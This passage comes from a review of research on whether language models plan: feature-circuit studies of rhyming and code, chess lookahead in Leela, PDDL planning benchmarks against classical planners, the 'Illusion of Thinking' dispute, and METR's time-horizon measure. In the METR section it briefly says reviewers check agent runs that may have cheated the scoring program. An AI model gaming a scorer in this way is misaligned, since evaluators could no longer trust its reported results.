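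A small arithmetic experiment avoids the problem of a goal that is already in the prompt. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. On this question, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer instead, the model never wrote "1". Steering must therefore have affected the number directly, as well as through the verb. This is fairly good evidence of planning over two tokens, but steering worked unusually well on this question. Across the test questions, it changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time.

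### Short-range planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen used feature circuits to study five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They started with agreement between neighbouring words, as in "an accountant". Claude 4 Sonnet generated descriptions of professions and objects, which the researchers filtered by hand and rewrote where necessary. Of the resulting 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an". The two smallest models always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in more than 80% of those cases.

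The circuits contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", at the point where the model predicted the article. When the researchers switched these features off, the models became less likely to correctly predict "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the correct article became much more likely. Doing the same to random features did not help. The changes had little effect on "a", which the models tended to predict anyway.

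The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature but prevented all other features from responding. The effect was much weaker, so "accountant" must have worked partly through other features, including some that promote a particular article. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights had similar features but often didn't activate enough of them. These results support the claim that the largest of the five models plans one word ahead.

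The results on verse were less positive. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model complete the couplets. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its circuits suggest that the rhyme had little influence on how it began most second lines. On the carrot couplet, such a model would write "His hunger was like a" without using the sound of "grab it". Near the end of the line, features that mark an approaching line ending would make it attend to "grab it" and copy the sound. When they strengthened these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon.

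They then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added the features for another sound at seven times their usual strength. The largest model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Many of the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, and in the two largest models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

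The researchers then tested whether those new words prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the new one and had the model complete each, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the new words had not made that rhyme more likely. This counts against backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for specific words that became active shortly before the word itself. Strengthening a "night" feature in the middle of a simple story could make a model write not just "night" but "in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the earlier words to it.

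### Why the verdicts differ

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes, but features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where features for the sound and for compulsion (from "had to grab") combined to select "habit". The researchers concluded that the model had improvised the rhyme.

| Study | Models | Position changed | Test | Verdict on couplets |
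|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | The last word and the words before it change | Plans a particular word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Last word of the first line, or line break | The model can restore the rhyme without the first line | All 23 plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | The new words make the new rhyme easier than the old words do | Little backward planning |
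| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Last word of the first line, and line break | The last word changes | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier token | The next word, a middle word and the last word change | Improvises |

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, because all three 2026 studies tested Qwen3-14B and reached different conclusions. One counts it among the models that plan, another finds that it plans little in verse, and the third finds no use of the line break. All three could be right if the model takes the rhyme directly from the first line but does not use it in the second until it chooses the last three words. Patching the line break would then have no effect. The last few words would often suggest the rhyme even without the first line, but the second line as a whole would show little preparation.

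The position matters because a plan does not have to be stored at the line break. Ma and Rui show that most models keep taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Such a model could still use that rhyme in choosing every word of the second line, so their result is evidence about where the information is stored, not about whether the model plans.

The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so only the remaining words can suggest the rhyme, and even slight preparation can raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model can then find a rhyming word whatever comes before it, so a helpful context may add little. Their test measures whether preparation makes a noticeable difference in normal writing, which is harder to show.

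What the model is supposed to be planning also matters. The "rabbit" feature represented a particular word, while the steering vectors of Maar and colleagues represented a sound. When the researchers tried to steer towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. A model that has planned only the sound can avoid words that make rhyming difficult, but it can't choose a comparison to lead up to a particular word such as "rabbit".

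The result depends on the task because planning helps a model more with some words than with others. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires information about the next word, and the choice comes up constantly in training text. A model writing a couplet can usually choose the rhyming word late, since many words rhyme and most lines can end in several ways. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning separately for each kind of task, starting with those that reduce the training loss most.

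The couplet studies most plausibly show that open models of this size commonly prepare for a rhyme over the last few words of a line. Evidence that a model chooses a particular word before the line begins is much rarer, and the best example is still Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Planning in computer code

A program often has to end in a particular way to work, so planning might help a model more with code than with verse. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve and looked for features that promoted a later token. They classified the model as planning on 13 problems and improvising on 11. The other 36 fit neither category.

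One problem required sorting a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. After writing "sorted(marks", the model had to add a comma and then an instruction containing the digit 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the digit. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test.

Another example is less convincing. The model had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Suppressing features for "2" led it to write a different program that failed. But the researchers traced the plan back to the first layer at the word "find" in the prompt. The word "tetrahedral" probably came after "find", and a hidden state cannot contain information about later words. The feature at "find" may therefore have affected the program's general form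 without representing the 2 in the formula.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of 13 planning problems. In the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan. This seems reasonable, though the planning problems may also have been harder. The instruction-tuned version had a perfect score on both groups only because the researchers had selected problems it could solve.

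### An earlier case from chess

In a couplet, it is hard to say which word a model should be planning. Chess puzzles avoid this problem because they have a known best line of play. Jenner and colleagues used such puzzles in 2024 to test the network inside Leela Chess Zero. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a position with its own hidden states, so they could patch the states for one square at a time.

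In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers made a slightly different position by changing one piece or square, then patched hidden states from Leela's run on that position into its run on the original. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's, so the difference was likely to depend on calculation rather than the position's general appearance.

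They repeated this on 22,500 puzzles. Patching the third move's destination square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

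One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads followed the way a particular piece moves. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. This suggests that the network was computing what the piece would do after it arrived.

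The evidence is stronger than in most of the verse studies because it covers thousands of positions and includes part of the route by which a later move affects an earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues kept only hard puzzles that the network solved, 22,500 out of 900,000, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Unlike a language model, the network receives the whole board at once, has attention that runs in every direction, and outputs one move instead of writing a sequence. The study shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead within a single pass, but not that next-token training on text produces the same ability.

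### Short spans, few prompts and missing features

In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. The sorting example also covered eight tokens, and "an accountant" covers only two. But the delivery and block-stacking plans that the best models of 2026 can write have hundreds of steps. The experiments don't show whether latent planning contributes to plans of that length or whether the models work them out entirely in written reasoning.

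The tests also use few prompts. The 95% interval for Gemma-3-27B is wide because the rate varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of lines. Lindsey and colleagues report that their circuits gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

Transcoders and similar feature dictionaries are incomplete, so a plan can go undetected. Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the planned word when they tested the choice between "el" and "la" in Spanish, so their interventions had little effect. Their method of finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so some of the original rhyme may have remained when they tried to suppress it. This makes their negative result on couplets less certain. Holding attention fixed also means that the circuit can't show why a model attends to the first line when it does.

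Strong interventions can make it look as if a model uses a plan when it doesn't. Nainani and colleagues excluded cases where suppressing a feature produced nonsense, but a weaker disturbance could change a line without making it obviously incoherent. Patching with a hidden state from a real sentence reduces this risk and needs no feature dictionary. Researchers could therefore use it to repeat the couplet experiments on much larger open models, including Kimi K3.

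## Benchmarks that check complete plans

The experiments on hidden states cover plans of a few tokens. To test whether a model can produce a plan of a hundred steps, researchers give it a formal planning problem and run a plan validator on its answer. This works with any model that outputs text, including the leading ones whose weights are secret.

### From a problem file to a score

A benchmark problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language consists of two files. The domain file describes one kind of problem, such as delivering packages by truck, and defines the possible actions. Driving could look like this:

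```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from - city ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The names that start with a question mark are blanks to be filled in with a particular truck and two cities. The last two lines give the preconditions and effects from the earlier delivery example, and "not" marks a fact that becomes false.

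The task file then describes one problem in that domain:

```
(:objects truck1 - truck  parcel1 - package  paris london - city)
(:init (at truck1 paris) (at parcel1 paris) (road paris london))
(:goal (at parcel1 london))
```

The model has to answer with a list of actions with the blanks filled in, such as `(drive truck1 paris london)`. Corrêa and colleagues put both files in the prompt, along with solved examples from two other domains and a short checklist of requirements. They allowed one attempt per task, ran the validator on each answer, and counted the tasks with a valid plan, a measure planning researchers call coverage.

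Other benchmarks describe the problem in English. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reproduces an example whose prompt begins "I am playing with a set of blocks" and then lists the actions, the starting position and the goal in ordinary sentences. The model's answer has to be translated into formal actions before a validator can check it, and a translation mistake can make a correct plan look wrong.

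A validator also shows how a plan fails. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluated four older models, including GPT-4o, on problems in five domains. Of the failed plans, 89% contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. Most of the others used only legal actions but did not reach the goal.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

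Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues did much of the early work. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which need plans of 2 to 16 steps. The renamed problems on which GPT-4 did badly come from a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The name comes from an older planning domain by Drew McDermott, which disguised a task of moving cargo with limited fuel. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld instead so that they could compare the results with those on the original.

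Blocksworld problems can be disguised by replacing the original names with misleading words (the deceptive form) or meaningless strings (the randomized form). GPT-3 solved none of the 600 deceptive problems and one of the randomized ones. GPT-4 solved 206 problems with the original names, 26 with the deceptive names and 12 with the randomized ones. On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 also wasn't clearly more successful when the shortest plan had fewer steps, although shorter plans should be easier to find by searching.

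Results improved in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the deceptive ones and 37.3% of the randomized ones. It also solved 94% of 200 problems in Logistics, a delivery domain with trucks and aeroplanes. Comparisons with earlier figures require some care, because a problem's wording affects scores even when the problem isn't disguised. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that ordinary language models did better on Blocksworld in English than in the formal language.

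PlanBench leaves recent models little room to improve. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since extended to newer models) tested Gemini-3-flash without tools on problems from four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised version of Logistics. The model scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on each set. PlanBench has also been public for years, so its problems may have been in the training text.

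The same experiments gave much lower scores for GPT-5.4, with 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld and 49.3% on Logistics. Planning ability alone probably does not explain the low scores, since o1-preview had done much better on Logistics in 2024. La Malfa and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare each answer with a reference plan instead of using a validator. When they repeated the judging on the same GPT-5.4 answers, the scores on the four sets varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. Such a judge might also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference, whereas a validator accepts any valid plan and gives the same result each time.

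The experiments also show why a test of planning has to exclude outside software. GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld rose to 100% when it only had to translate the problem into formal files, with help from other software agents, and a classical planner then found the plan.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues built a harder test from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in total, using the competition's ranges for problem size. Because the tasks were new, a model could not have memorized the solutions, although it might know the domains well. The models could not use tools, and VAL checked every plan.

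The comparison programs were three classical planners, which search for a plan systematically. LAMA is a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Scorpion Maidu solved 234 tasks, the most of the three, followed by DecStar with 227 and LAMA with 204. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, Gemini 3 Pro 233, GPT-5 205, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and DeepSeek-R1 157. GPT-4.1, which had less outcome training for reasoning than GPT-5, solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

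The "renamed" columns below give the results after Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
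| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern with robots | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: carry lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
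| Transport: deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

The lead of 11 tasks is narrow, and each model had a single attempt, so another run could change the order. The result also depends on the choice of domains. In Childsnack and Spanner together, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains, it solved 156 and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Running all three classical planners on every task would solve at least 253, because the best planner differs between domains. The results support the claim that the best language models now rival individual planners, but not the claim that they are better at planning in general.

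Even so, the plans are long enough to disprove the old view that language models can solve only tiny problems. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for a Miconic task. By comparison, the longest plans in PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems have 16 steps.

The language models use far more computing resources than the planners in this comparison. The planners run on a single processor core, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory, and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. The planners might score higher with more time and memory.

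### Testing for dependence on familiar names

New tasks protect against memorized answers, but a model may still rely on the meanings of words such as "drive" and "truck". Renaming the actions and objects removes these hints without changing the problem.

In the experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, stronger models depended less on names. Renaming reduced DeepSeek-R1's coverage by 41%, GPT-5's by 26%, Gemini 3 Pro's by 13% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the original names and none after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, so extra computation explains part of its stable score.

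Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, changed the names gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with a growing share of the names of actions and facts replaced by meaningless tokens:

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
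| 100% | 40.0% |

With only 40 problems, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall fall is fairly convincing because every row used the same problems. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold, but it never declined to answer.

As with GPT-4, the drop could come from trouble understanding the actions rather than from failing to recall a plan. Success on renamed problems is more informative than failure, because a model that still writes valid plans cannot be depending on the names.

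A model might still recognize a renamed domain from its structure. The Gemini models expose some of their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the renamed domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) but never the other four. For instance, it identified a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban.

Coverage fell by seven tasks both in the domains that the model recognized, from 104 to 97, and in those it did not, from 141 to 134. Recognition therefore seems to have contributed little to the high score, because otherwise coverage should have fallen mainly in the unrecognized domains. The comparison is imperfect because a model might use a familiar method without naming the domain in its reasoning.

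Another safeguard is to test models on newly invented domains. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two, one about assigning internet traffic to servers and one about placing hospital patients in suitable beds. The models they tested did not do systematically worse on these than on three classical domains, although the new domains still used meaningful action names.

### Fixed recipes and shortest plans

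Even when the tasks and names are new, a model can still use a recipe that works for every problem in a domain. In the reasoning that Corrêa and colleagues inspected, Gemini models often used the Blocksworld recipe described earlier, unstacking everything before they built anything. Corrêa and colleagues also note that language models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of actions, such as Childsnack and Spanner. On the largest problems, the main difficulty may be applying a simple recipe hundreds of times without a mistake.

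Many everyday plans can be made by applying a recipe correctly, but this is a different ability from searching among alternatives, and a total score across domains hides the difference. Sokoban is a better test of search because one careless push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini's lower score doesn't prove that its search is weak, because keeping track of a large grid in text is also difficult.

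Requiring the shortest plan makes some recipes useless. In the earlier example of a ten-block tower whose top block has to go on the table, the recipe takes 17 moves when one is enough. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give partial credit for plan length:

score = length of the shortest plan ÷ length of the model's plan

The recipe would score 1/17, or about 0.06, on that problem, and an invalid plan would score 0. In their tests without interaction, successful plans had an average score of 0.95, and 83% were as short as possible. However, those tests used fairly small problems and older models. Corrêa and colleagues did not require shortest plans, and they say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when a task requires them.

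A benchmark's prompt must state the standard used for scoring. If the prompt specifies a shortest plan but the validator accepts any valid one, the model may try to solve a harder problem than the one it is scored on. This happened in the best-known dispute about puzzle tests.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, using a program to check every move. It reported that the models fail completely once a puzzle exceeds a certain size. Newspapers widely covered the result as evidence that the models could not really reason.

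Most of the argument was about two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of an actor and an agent must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

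Shojaee and colleagues reported that accuracy on each puzzle fell to nearly zero as the puzzle's size increased. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general methods for solving planning problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that apparent failures of reasoning in the experiments had several other causes. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the reply. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke and said it was full of errors. Several of its objections were still correct.

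Some of the River Crossing problems had no solution. Those with six or more pairs used a boat that held only three people, and such a boat can get at most five pairs across. The program counted every answer to these problems as a failure, so a correct answer that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

Lawsen also objected that the largest Hanoi solutions did not fit into the space available. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten:

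| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Approximate tokens | Fits within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with room for some reasoning |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

A score of zero for 13 or more disks is therefore not evidence about planning. But most models had already failed with fewer than nine disks, where the answer is short, as Lawsen acknowledges in a corrected version. Lawsen suggests that these models stopped early because they wrongly predicted that they would run out of space, and quotes one model's output about stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

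In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper and removed the Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the models stopped to save space, because stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished but wouldn't produce an illegal move.

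Other researchers tested directly whether output length explained the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that its 30,000-token limit cut off no Hanoi answers, so the limit was not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

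On River Crossing, the same experiments strongly supported the critics. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The larger problem is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips without separating any actor from their agent. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

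Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with the small problems with a two-person boat. Shojaee and colleagues had found that most of the models they tested failed to get three pairs across in such a boat, which takes 11 trips. These failures were real, but they reflected the particular models rather than a limit on reasoning models in general.

In Blocks World, the prompt required the minimum number of moves, but the checking program accepted any valid solution. Lawsen points out that a suitable algorithm can easily find a nearly shortest solution, while finding a shortest one is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know no fast method that always works. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a corrected prompt, so it is unclear how much the mismatch affected the scores.

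It is still unclear what the Hanoi failures below 12 disks measure. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, and the models failed at about the same number of disks as before. They present this as a further weakness in reasoning, but the result also suggests that the original failures had little to do with finding a plan. Lawsen's test supports this second interpretation, because several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the algorithm is so well known that the models may have memorized it.

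*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to small, random errors in execution that accumulate over many moves. The researchers asked models for the first part of a 10-disk solution and labelled the disks in random order, so a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as their error model predicted. A constant error rate does not fit all of the Apple results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12 disks.

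The sudden drop is not itself evidence against planning. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They had proposed that a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, but a small error rate per move can also cause a sudden drop, because each additional Hanoi disk doubles the number of moves. A program that followed the right algorithm with a 0.1% chance of error per move would succeed 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12.

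A better puzzle test would therefore confirm that each problem has a solution, allow ample tokens for the answer, and record whether a failed answer was illegal, unfinished or cut off. It would also include a condition in which the model is given the plan, as Sinha and colleagues did in their test of execution. The test by Corrêa and colleagues meets only part of this standard. They left the output limits at the providers' defaults, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so it may have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens rather than because it planned poorly.

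### Impossible goals and newer tests

Impossible problems are useful when the benchmark gives credit for recognizing them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten by modifying solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck from the city where a package had to go. The models could answer that no plan existed, but they did so in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those answers came from a single problem in which a robot could never pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable problems, they declared the goal impossible once.

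A benchmark with only solvable problems would not have revealed this tendency to always write a plan. The researchers chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 because these models do not reason at length on their own. They are well behind the models of late 2026, so their low rate of recognizing unsolvable problems may not apply to current systems. According to the same paper, o1-preview recognized 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in earlier research.

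Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had the models act one step at a time in a simulator that let them check the current state. This should never be harder than writing the whole plan at once, because a model can write the plan first and then carry it out. But the best success rate on solvable problems fell from 78% to 40%. An illegal action ended the attempt, and the models checked the state before only 7% of their actions. They seem to have committed to actions before working out a complete plan.

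There appear to be no results on the 360 competition tasks for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. The closest recent evidence comes from *MindTopo* (September 2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning and planning. GPT-6 Astra completed 82% of the easy planning tasks and 18% of the hard ones, while people completed almost all of the easy ones. These tasks differ greatly from written planning tasks, and a model can fail them by misjudging a spatial layout as well as by planning badly. But the results show that tests of complete plans can still be difficult for the strongest models, even though PlanBench no longer is.

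## Measuring how long a task a model can finish

A plan validator needs a list of the possible actions and an exact goal. Much of the work people give to AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) has neither. An agent looking for a bug in a large program can't list its options in advance, because it discovers them as it goes. Researchers often compare agents on such work by how long the tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon, in March 2025.

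### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which mostly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. METR hires people with relevant skills to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 60, 120 and 240 minutes, the human time is 120 minutes.
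2. METR runs the model six times on each task, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run, and reviewers check runs that may have cheated the program.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

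log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to finish the task. METR fits α and β separately for each model. A higher α raises the chance of success at every task length, and a higher β makes it fall faster as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.2 ÷ 0.6 = 7, and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is log 4 = 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.386) ÷ 0.6 = 4.69, and the 80% horizon is only 26 minutes. The same curve gives a chance of success at any other length:

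| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

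The people METR hires are new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes (about three to 12 hours).

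The choice of tasks also affected the measured speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

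The new task set also soon became too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures, the data barely constrain the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

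Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more than the trend. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating those times as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also changes every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. This reasoning would not hold if METR's stronger testers had worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

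### The update of November 2026

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be 7.5 times the January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, though the tasks differ.

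The models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, links this weakness to training. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

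Horizons on everyday work may also be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their models do inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to extrapolate the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A shorter horizon on everyday work is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

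### Equal multiples of time, unequal difficulty

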